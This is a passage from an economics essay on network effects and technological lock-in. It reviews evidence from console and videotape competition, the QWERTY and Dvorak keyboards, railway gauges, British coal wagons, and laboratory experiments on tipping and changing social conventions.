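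To measure tipping, they simulate the market 5,000 times and record the larger console's average share of all consoles sold after 25 months. Then they repeat the exercise with buyers who care less about the number of games. The difference between the two averages is the concentration that network effects have added. They did this first for two identical consoles and then for the real ones:

| | Taste for games at 25–75% of its estimated strength | Taste for games at its estimated strength |
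|---|---|---|
| Two identical consoles: average share of the larger | About 50% | 83% |
| Two identical consoles: winner | Almost a tie | The console that buyers initially favour, in 55% of simulations |
| PlayStation and Nintendo 64: average share of the larger | 55–59% | 83% |
| PlayStation and Nintendo 64: winner | Nintendo, in every simulation | Sony, in 84% of simulations |

Network effects raise concentration in the actual market by at least 23 percentage points. Concentration hardly changes as buyers' taste for games rises from a quarter to three quarters of its estimated strength, but the market tips as that taste approaches full strength. Urn models have a similar threshold, but this model includes forward-looking buyers and real cost figures.

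In simulations with identical consoles, network effects make it likely that one console will dominate, but each has a roughly equal chance of winning, much as Arthur's theory predicts. With the real consoles, network effects change which firm wins. When games matter less, Nintendo wins because its console was cheaper to make, at $122 compared with $147. When games matter more, Sony usually wins because it attracted more games for any given number of owners, though even then Nintendo wins by chance about one time in six.

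Sony had built that advantage deliberately. It charged software firms a royalty of $9 a game, half of Nintendo's $18, and its discs made games cheaper to develop. By June 1997 there were 285 games for the PlayStation and 17 for the Nintendo 64. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta note that Sony was determined to have as many games as possible because of what it had learned from Betamax.

The size of the tipping effect depends heavily on how patient buyers are. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta assume that buyers value a benefit next month at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and so a benefit a year away at 28 per cent. If the monthly figure is 80 per cent, the yearly figure falls to 7 per cent and the market does not tip. They chose these figures rather than estimating them. They also left out falling production costs and lasting differences in taste, and they warn against reading the simulations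 as an explanation of what happened.

Nobody has applied exactly this measure to the videotape contest, but Park's results allow a rough comparison. Removing the network advantage in 1983 would have reduced VHS's share of American sales by at least 17 to 21 percentage points. This is fairly close to the figure for consoles, but it covers only one year's sales and takes that year's installed bases as given.

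Like Ohashi and Park, Liu (2014) finds that the loser could have won. Simulations of the same console contest suggest that Nintendo could have changed the outcome with different strategic decisions. A maker of durable goods has reason to charge eager buyers a high price first and reduce it later, but network effects favour starting low. The right balance is easier to find with a model estimated from the whole contest than it was for Nintendo in 1996 or Sony in 1978. The studies find that so many losers could have won partly because firms' decisions matter so much under positive feedback, and partly because of hindsight.

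Strong network effects do not by themselves show that buyers lost anything. Estimating a loss requires a comparison with what adopters would have done if they had coordinated. Caoui (2019), in *Estimating the Costs of Standardization*, attempted this for cinemas that replaced 35mm film with digital projection. Cinemas and film distributors each had little reason to switch to digital until the other did. Caoui estimates that the resulting delay reduced the industry's total gains by 19 per cent compared with a coordinated switch. Only 29 per cent of that loss came from adopters ignoring the benefits of their choice to others, so the textbook network effect reduced the gains by between 5 and 6 per cent.

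## Whether markets have been locked in to worse technologies

Caoui could estimate how much cinemas lost by switching slowly because they eventually switched, leaving records of both technologies in wide use. Most alleged cases of lock-in offer no such comparison. Besides videotape, the best-known are the QWERTY keyboard, railway track gauge, the light-water nuclear reactor and the petrol car. Anyone who claims a market is stuck with a worse technology has to show that an early accident helped it get ahead, that feedback entrenched it, that a better option was available, and that switching would have been worth the cost. Few of these cases have good evidence on all four points.

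### How QWERTY became the standard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the leading example of lock-in. The layout comes from a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed with several partners from 1867. Each key swung a metal arm, or typebar, up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. If a typebar jammed near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes first arranged the keys alphabetically, then rearranged them to reduce jams during about six years of work on the machine. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics almost completed the layout.

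QWERTY's early lead was small. The machine cost $125, and the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR. According to David, those ten letters are enough to write more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

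David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to the Remington from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

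*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replied that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative and had won against real competition. Popular histories gave great weight to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, in which Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, beat a rival who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter version of their argument published in *Reason*, points out that such contests were common and that Caligraph typists set records too. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph in a five-minute test in February 1889, whereas McGurrin had won a five-minute contest the previous August with 95.8.

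These results discredit the story that one contest made QWERTY dominant. But they hardly show that QWERTY won because it was faster, since Osborne reached the higher speed on a rival keyboard, though his text may have been easier. Puffert adds that David never treated the contest as decisive. In David's account, it mattered because it advertised touch typing, which schools then taught only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they give no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

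A merger may partly explain QWERTY's dominance, which David attributes to feedback. Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2010), in *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, report that in March 1893 five leading manufacturers, including Remington and Caligraph, came under a single owner, the Union Typewriter Company. All five adopted QWERTY, and it was the standard by June 1898. A firm that controlled the largest makers could have imposed a common keyboard by itself, although it would still have had good reason to choose the one that most typists knew.

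### Whether the layout was an accident

Yasuoka and Yasuoka trace the QWERTY layout to a series of unrelated demands. Many early customers were telegraph operators, who typed messages as they heard them in Morse code. In American Morse, Z is easy to confuse with S followed by E, so an operator needed S close to both Z and E. In 1882 the company that sold the Remington moved M and swapped C with X to avoid infringing earlier patents. Yasuoka and Yasuoka reject the popular claim that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, because operators had to keep up with the sender.

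The typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that Sholes carefully designed the QWERTY layout so that neighbouring typebars carried letters that rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together only 146 times. With the later Dvorak layout on the same machine, they would have done so 2,358 times, and with an alphabetical layout even more.

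Yasuoka and Yasuoka had rejected an older version of this theory, in which Sholes put common pairs on opposite sides of the circle. They found that the typebars for E and R, the second most common pair, were only 16 degrees apart. But the 44 typebars were spaced about 8 degrees apart, so E and R had another bar between them. Sholes may therefore have kept common pairs from being adjacent without moving them far apart.

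It is harder to show that Sholes did this on purpose. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents from the typewriter's developers and found only a few minor references to the keyboard's design. They think the partners were protecting a trade secret. But the documents would mention the design just as rarely if nobody considered it important, and Sholes's partner James Densmore wrote in 1872 that a change of keyboard made "but little or no difference". The count of letter pairs is better evidence because it is much lower for Sholes's layout than for the others.

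Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY is not an example of path dependence, but this does not follow from its being well designed. From about 1900, typewriters that let users see the print replaced the older machine, and their typebars jammed for different reasons. QWERTY survived this change, and Arthur's theory allows for such lock-in without an initial accident. Kay had earlier used probability theory and text searches to test several supposed myths about QWERTY in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), and judged that the evidence strongly supported arguments David had made.

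### Whether typists would gain from switching

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and his colleague William Dealey patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard in 1936. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s that supposedly showed the new keyboard's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that were right, QWERTY would be an extremely expensive mistake.

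Liebowitz and Margolis write in Reason that they searched several national libraries for the Navy's report before getting a copy from a group that promotes the Dvorak layout. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18, who received more training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28 per cent. The two gains are not comparable, because the Navy used the first and last tests for the Dvorak group but averaged the first four and the last four for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the layout's patent, ran the experiment.

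Later experiments found much smaller effects:

| Experiment | Training on Dvorak | Speed compared with the typists' old speed on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | More than 100 hours | About the same |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | 2.4% slower |

The Navy's typists also regained their old speed unusually quickly, after an average of 52 hours according to MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*.

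The experiment for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government, had the best comparison group. Earl Strong of Pennsylvania State University retrained ten typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias in turn, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Twenty typists are also too few to reveal a difference of a few per cent.

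West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced QWERTY typists on both keyboards as they typed common pairs of letters. They were 4 per cent faster on Dvorak, although typing pairs is not the same as typing continuous text. Puffert reports an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6 per cent from the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, and an estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Galbraith and Kay doubt that Dvorak has any advantage. Typing is faster when the hands alternate, and on QWERTY they do so for six of the ten most common pairs of letters and four of the five most common groups of three, though these fifteen combinations are a small sample of written English.

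Suppose Dvorak is 4 per cent faster and that retraining takes 100 hours, during which the typist does no useful work. The typist must then type for 2,500 hours to make up the lost time, which takes about two years at five hours a day. With a 10 per cent advantage, it would take 1,000 hours, or less than a year.

Someone with a long career ahead might gain from retraining, but an employer might not, because a retrained typist can leave for another job. David gave this as a reason why employers did not pay for retraining. It could explain why they passed up a gain of a few per cent, but not why they would all refuse an investment that paid for itself in ten days, which Liebowitz and Margolis calculate as a return of about 2,200 per cent a year.

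Beginners have no old skill to lose, so even a slightly better layout would be worth learning if every keyboard they used had it. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that retraining is almost the only obstacle to changing layouts on a computer, and that few users have chosen Dvorak. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) gives a likely reason, which is that a Dvorak typist is inconvenienced again by every borrowed or shared computer. This recurring inconvenience is a network effect, and it can keep people on QWERTY even if they would prefer Dvorak.

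History probably left most people with a slightly slower keyboard, but many of them lose little by it. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group consisted of slow, careful typists, who have little use for a faster layout. For trained typists, switching would seldom have been worth the trouble.

The argument over Dvorak is also only partly relevant to David's claim about the 1890s, because Dvorak's keyboard did not exist when QWERTY became the standard. The relevant comparison is with rivals from that decade such as the Ideal keyboard, which none of these experiments tested.

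### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways offer better evidence because different regions chose different gauges and some later converted. More than half of the world's routes use George Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have favoured a broader one. Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early lines elsewhere. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same railway. Puffert argues that the world's gauges would have developed differently if that team had won the contract, which makes this one of the subject's clearest examples of an early accident.

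The greater problem was having many gauges at once. From the late 1830s, engineers in several new regions chose broad gauges because Stephenson's gauge left too little room for powerful locomotives. Improvements in locomotive design soon removed most of that advantage. By the 1860s others were choosing narrow gauges, which allowed sharper curves and so needed fewer bridges and tunnels in hilly country. Later lines nearly always matched the ones they joined, so a region could keep its first engineers' choice for a century. Puffert, in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, counts six gauges in extensive use on early North American railways.

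Where the railway gauge changes, freight and passengers usually have to change trains. This mattered little to the first builders, who mostly wanted to serve local traffic. When long-distance traffic grew in North America, the railways soon agreed on a common gauge, with help from companies whose lines crossed several regions. In 1886 railways in the American South converted about 13,000 miles of track in two days. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this, since the companies that paid for the conversion also gained from it.

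Other regions have found it harder to standardise their railway gauges. Australia and Argentina still have three gauges each, and Spain's differs from that of France. Converting Spain's railways would cost an estimated $5 billion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the change would have to save $250 million a year indefinitely to be worthwhile. The cost depends mainly on how much track a country has, and the benefit depends on how much traffic crosses the border. If a country builds a large network before it trades much with its neighbours, conversion may therefore be too expensive by the time it would be useful.

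Wherever railways have converted to a common gauge, they have chosen one of the earliest gauges. Puffert, however, attributes the losses mainly to poor foresight rather than market failure. Engineers who would now prefer a broader gauge than Stephenson's do not think the gain would justify conversion. The evidence is strong that accident and feedback shaped the world's gauges and that other choices would have been better, but whether conversion is worthwhile varies from place to place.

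British coal wagons are a stronger example of a worthwhile change that did not happen. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year on the investment. Va Nee Van Vleck had defended the small wagons, arguing that they saved on road haulage by delivering small loads close to the customer, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

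The railways did not make the change because their own return would have been much lower than society's. Regulations required them to carry the collieries' wagons at fixed rates or pay heavy compensation, and they would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared only once the government had nationalised the mines and railways after the Second World War.

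Puffert thinks this case appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a remediable inefficiency, although Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules on ownership and compensation, a cost that Liebowitz and Margolis would count. The rules also came from the government, so the case shows a failure of regulation as well as of the market.

### Reactors and cars

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Engineers adapted the design from the reactors of American nuclear submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argued, in a history that Puffert summarises, that Cold War politics then hurried the design into civilian use because showing that nuclear technology had peaceful uses seemed more urgent than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers learned from each reactor they built, which made the same design the sensible choice for the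 next power station.

This is good evidence of an early lead that had little to do with the needs of power stations. The navy and the government knew what they wanted, so the lead was not an accident in the everyday sense. It could still count as one of Arthur's small events, because an observer who compared only the costs of generating electricity would have missed it. The feedback came from learning, so it did not depend on electricity companies caring which reactor others used.

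There is much less evidence that a better reactor was available. Cowan gives scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, but neither design has had nearly as much investment as light-water reactors. A comparison of present costs would therefore reflect engineers' experience with each design as well as its merits. The cost of catching up is just as uncertain, and the first buyers would have to pay much of it.

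The argument that petrol cars were a worse technology that won by accident has the same gap, and the evidence of an accident is weaker. Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol cars all sold in substantial numbers in the United States. Manufacturers may have had lasting reasons to favour the petrol models that Arthur credits with the early lead. A tank of petrol took a car much further than a battery did, and a driver could refill it in minutes.

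Positive feedback surely helped petrol cars later, as filling stations spread and manufacturers spent heavily on improving engines. But nobody knows how much the same money would have improved steam engines or batteries. Today's electric cars show that much better batteries were possible, but not that anyone could have made them in 1910.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Writers on lock-in picked these technologies because they looked like mistakes, so the list cannot show how common mistakes are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technical standards were real mistakes and that all 20 looked like mistakes, as did 3 per cent of the 980 sound choices. About 49 standards would then look like mistakes, and two in five of those would be real ones, compared with one in fifty of all standards. Someone who knew only those 49 would greatly overestimate how often markets chose badly.

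David acknowledged in 1985 that the story of QWERTY "does not establish how much of the world works this way", though he believed there were many similar cases. Lewin notes that other economists still made QWERTY the standard example of path dependence. David later repeated that only empirical research could show how important path dependence is.

Discrediting famous examples does not show how common mistakes are either. Even if researchers picked five standards at random and found that none was a mistake, the true proportion of mistakes could be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a proportion above 5 per cent, they would need 59 randomly chosen standards with no mistakes among them. The famous cases also may not be the worst ones. Dvorak's keyboard is famous partly because its inventor and supporters spent decades promoting it.

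One remedy is to study settings, such as farming, that have many similar contests between technologies and a record of those that lost. Farmers can control pests with chemicals or partly with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills the insects. Cowan and Philip Gunby found that either method can therefore become locked in locally, depending on what the neighbours use. Because farmers in different districts choose between the same two methods, researchers can compare places where each has prevailed.

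Fourie, in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, applies the idea to academic papers. Citations would be path dependent if early citations that reveal little about a paper's quality still had a lasting effect on how often scholars cite it. Publication records include papers that hardly anyone noticed, whereas a failed typewriter may leave only a patent. As with videotape formats, it is difficult to measure quality separately from popularity.

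Another remedy is to study one transition closely enough to estimate what would have happened otherwise, as Caoui did for cinemas and Scott for coal wagons. Both estimates depended on evidence about how the better technology performed in practice. Economists can therefore measure losses most reliably in markets that eventually switched to the better technology, while markets still locked in to a worse one are the hardest to identify.

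## What happens when adoption is rerun in experiments

The videotape contest happened only once, but experimenters can create a market where they know which option is better, restart it many times from the same point, and count how often the worse option wins. How often it wins depends largely on whether participants benefit from choosing what others choose.

### Songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with no downloads and participants also saw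 how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

The songs appeared in random order in a grid in the first experiment, and in a single column with the most downloaded at the top in the second. In both experiments, hits took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

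Quality had more influence as the experiments went on. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed the experiments by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing the song ranking in each half with the independent group's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Even samples of independent listeners would not reach 1, because small samples differ by chance, so the table includes such samples as a benchmark.

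| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, average of the eight worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| First experiment, independent listeners | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Second experiment, average of the eight worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Second experiment, independent listeners | 0.83 | 0.75 |

By the second half of the first experiment, download counts barely distorted the ranking. In the second experiment, the gap narrowed by about two thirds, but it widened in one of the eight worlds, where a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the other seven worlds' favourite.

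Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found a likely reason for the recovery. The counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. People who played a good song with few downloads therefore still tended to download it.

Salganik and Watts tried a harsher test in 2008. In two worlds they let downloads build up and then reversed the chart, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the least popular song's count, and so on through all 24 pairs. This made the worse song look more popular in 20 of the pairs. The false counts won the worse songs extra downloads, but van de Rijt finds that the better song regained ground in all 20. The recovery was incomplete when the experiment ended. Among the later half of participants, the song that had been first beat the one that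 had been last by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other.

### When a false lead corrects itself

As in urn models, a lead lasts only if the next people choose the leader at least as often as earlier people did. For example, imagine that 15 per cent of people would choose option A without guidance, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If a second group of the same size gives equal weight to its own taste and to A's share of earlier choices, 55 per cent of it will choose A. A's share of all choices then falls to 75 per cent, so fewer people in the next group choose it, and eventually B takes the lead.

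Even strong social pressure can fall short of this condition. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several of Asch's assistants, posing as participants, all give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, but this fell to 9 per cent when one other person answered correctly.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment, long enough for the shares to settle. It had 5,068 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two environmental proposals. Among participants who weren't told what others had chosen, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option in each pair. Other participants saw false starting counts in which about 93 per cent of earlier choices were for the less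 popular option. The first 100 of them chose it about half the time, and later ones chose it less often. The other option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

The result changed in another version, where popularity also controlled which options people could see. Each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer automatically recorded it as the participant's choice. Under this rule, an option gains share whenever more than half of the people who see both prefer it, whatever its current share. The false counts stayed high for longer because few people had a choice. In two of the seven pairs, the worse option locked in after winning 54 and 55 per cent of the choices made by people who saw both. The 54 per cent figure is close enough to half that luck could explain it.

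### Platforms with a head start

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, studied a game in which participants earned less if they were alone on a platform, whereas listeners lose nothing by liking an unpopular song. Participants in groups of four repeatedly chose between two platforms. Each group had two people of each of two types, which might represent buyers and sellers. A participant earned more when more people of the other type chose the same platform, and less when the other person of their own type did.

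In one version, after an access fee, each person earned 9 points a round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Someone who left the worse platform while the other three stayed earned only 1, so everyone staying there was also an equilibrium.

Hossain and Morgan ran an experiment in which 80 people took part in markets of 15 rounds, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first third of each market, yet every market tipped to the better platform. When the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it took four rounds to reach a 90 per cent share. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

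The payoffs help explain why the groups left the worse platform so easily. Once one person has left, someone of the other type earns 2 points by staying and 7 by following. The third person to move loses 1 point at first, but the last then gains 8. A single person who tries the better platform can therefore set off most of the move, and loses only 6 points in one round if the attempt fails.

The economist Tom Bozzo objected that the experiment did not really include increasing returns as David understood them, so the result was no surprise (Bozzo, 2009). The objection has some force because, although the game has a network effect, payoffs depend only on which platform each of the four players is on in the current round. Five rounds on the worse platform may create habits and expectations, but they do not build up a stock of trained typists or films.

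Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, showed that the result was fragile even without such a legacy. They ran the game with 108 business students in Norway, 48 with the original payoffs and 60 with a single payoff raised in each version. In the version described above, a participant on the worse platform with both people of the other type and no rival of their own type earned 19 points instead of 8. Nobody can earn this payoff once all four participants have settled on one platform, so standard theory predicts that raising it will make no difference.

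It made a large difference. The table shows the better platform's average share, after both platforms had opened, in the last of the three markets each student played.

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, with the higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| Worse, with the lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| Better, with the lower fee | 99% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland attribute this to reinforcement, the tendency to repeat choices that have earned a lot before. Someone whose rival leaves for the better platform may suddenly earn 19 points on the worse one, which is a strong reason to stay.

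The head start also mattered here, contrary to the original finding. With the raised payoffs, a head start for the worse platform made participants about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. The estimate for the original payoffs was 9 points, but less certain. Each figure in the table comes from only four or five markets.

The groups in these failures did not agree on either platform, so they were not locked in to the wrong one. In the last market, 27 per cent of participants with the raised payoffs changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

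Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, varied how the competing platforms differed. Markets tipped to a platform that was better for everybody, even where both could survive in theory, but the two could coexist when neither was better for everybody.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

Participants in the platform game had a reason to leave the worse option. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority could overturn an established convention when the alternative was no better. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. The two players earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their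 partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was.

Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

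A quarter is enough because people remember only some of their encounters. Centola and colleagues assume that each person chooses the name most likely to match, based on about their last 12 partners. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that it appears in at least seven of 12 encounters is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent the chance is about 1 in 70, so a few people switch. Others then meet the new name more often, and if the share using it reaches 40 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 6. Longer memories make such majorities rarer and raise the share of confederates needed, though in the model it stays well below half.

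The 25 per cent figure is approximate, because the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, and nothing in between was tested. Centola and colleagues do not expect the same number to apply everywhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (2026), a simulation study, gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical range in this line of research and notes that the threshold varies with people's memory and the structure of their network.

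### Groups that keep a norm nobody wants

Confederates follow instructions regardless of their own payoffs. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, relied on ordinary participants to start a change. The 1,020 participants, all students, formed 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each person met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, blue paid everyone more, and every group adopted it. Then payoffs changed for one participant after another, at a rate they all knew, until green paid everyone more.

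Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group used the other colour. The first people to choose green therefore paid most. For someone who considers only the current round, green becomes the better choice once its share exceeds

critical mass = 1/2 − *b*/(2*p*),

where *b* is the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty. If *b* is 14 per cent of *p*, the critical mass is 43 per cent. If *b* is 40 per cent of *p*, it is 30 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would reach the critical mass by themselves only if it was below about 35 per cent.

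| Condition | Critical mass | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
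| Prize for the first to choose the eventual winner | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. In the baseline, groups kept using blue even after every member preferred green and could have worked out that the others did too. When participants could set the penalty, they raised it over time, especially after incurring a large one, which made change harder.

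The poll worked best of the measures that did not change rewards or penalties. It let people show that they wanted green without the risk of choosing it first. Instant information about choices had the opposite effect on many groups, because anyone who tried green quickly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. With six groups per condition, smaller differences are uncertain. For example, three of the smaller groups succeeded and none of the baseline groups did, but if group size had no effect, three successes would still all fall in the smaller groups about one time in eleven.

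The percentages in the two experiments on conventions measure different things. Andreoni and colleagues' critical mass is the share of people who must have changed before an ordinary person gains by following them. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary person gains by switching once about half of their recent encounters have used the new name, and 25 per cent is the share of committed people needed to bring the group to that point. A committed quarter can therefore get the group to adopt a name that is no better than the old one, while a group of 20 people who all want a change may never start it.

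### Which of these conditions held for video recorder buyers

The experiments' results probably differ mostly because the penalty for being in the minority differed. Music listeners faced no penalty, and the false leads in their experiment faded. Van de Rijt explicitly leaves open whether leads would also fade for technologies with increasing returns.

Early recorder buyers were more like the music listeners. Most of them bought no films, so it mattered little to them if their neighbours owned the other format. An early lead should therefore have been easy to reverse, as Beta's was. The contest became more like the platform and colour games once film rental spread, but VHS was already well ahead by then.

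Shops also decided which machines buyers saw. A household whose local dealer sold only RCA and Panasonic machines was much like the participants who saw only what two predecessors had chosen. In the experiment, restricting what people saw in this way allowed the worse option to lock in even though nobody gained by matching others. A similar restriction in shops could also have helped VHS before the availability of films influenced buyers, whichever format was better.

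In a group of four, one person's move changes what is best for the others, but no single household among millions could do that. The manufacturers were few and watched one another closely, so they resembled a laboratory group more than their customers did. RCA's choice of VHS encouraged other American brands to follow, much as the first move does in the platform game. But participants in that game could not communicate, whereas Sony and JVC negotiated directly for two years and still failed to agree. Each owned a format and stood to lose from adopting the other's.

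Laboratory participants could also switch in the next round for at most a fee or penalty, while a recorder owner had to buy another machine and might lose the use of their old tapes. The difficulty of switching did little to protect Beta's lead, because so few households owned a recorder when VHS overtook it.

Participants in the platform game also knew more about their payoffs than recorder buyers did, because they had a table of every possible result. Recorder buyers could compare prices and playing times, but in 1977 they could not know how many films each format would have in 1985. They also had no poll of other households' intentions, though sales reports and the list of brands behind each format gave them some idea.

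### Owners and large stakes

The share of laboratory markets that end up with the worse option does not show how often real markets do, because experimenters choose how strong the network effect is and how much better one option is than the other. Experiments are more useful for showing which changes in conditions alter the result. In the Norwegian study, for example, raising one payoff destroyed coordination.

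In most of these experiments, nobody owns the competing options. No firm can lower a price, build a factory, recruit partners or lengthen a tape, so the options stay as the experimenter designed them. CORE Econ's *Experiment 8 Competing standards*, a classroom exercise, does include owners. Three sellers of operating systems announce their prices each round and may offer a limited number of units at a discount. But none may charge less than the €5 production cost per unit, which rules out penetration pricing.

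The stakes are also small. The Norwegian students earned about 196 kroner each and the Californian students about $36, and a student who went first and failed lost only a little money in one round, whereas Matsushita had to commit itself to large factories. Larger sums might make people study the options more carefully, which should help the better one, or make them more reluctant to go first, which should help the established one. The second effect could be strong, because in the colour experiment people who tolerated risk were more likely to try green early, and most of those who did would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

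## How an established standard is displaced

Unlike participants in an experiment, users of an established standard may have machines, recordings or skills that lose their value if they switch. A market that has tipped also does not tip back when the original cause disappears. Established standards are still sometimes displaced. VHS recorders had nearly the whole market by 1988 but lost it to DVD players in the early 2000s.

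Suppose an established format is worth 10 to each user by itself and another 6 because so many others use it. A new format would also be worth an extra 6 if everyone used it, but it has no users yet. If it is worth 13 by itself, everyone would gain 3 by switching together, but anyone who switched alone would drop from 16 to 13. The table lists different ways to overcome this obstacle and how much the new format must be worth by itself for each to work.

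| How the change happens | Value the new format needs by itself |
|---|---|
| People choose a better product one at a time | More than 16 |
| A converter gives its users two thirds of the old network's benefit | More than 12 |
| A sponsor pays each early user 4 | More than 12 |
| Everyone switches at once, at a cost of 1 each | More than 11 |
| A new generation of equipment makes the old format's sponsor start again too | More than 10 |
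| People keep the old format and add the new one | More than its price, counting only what the old format cannot do |

### A better product or a new generation

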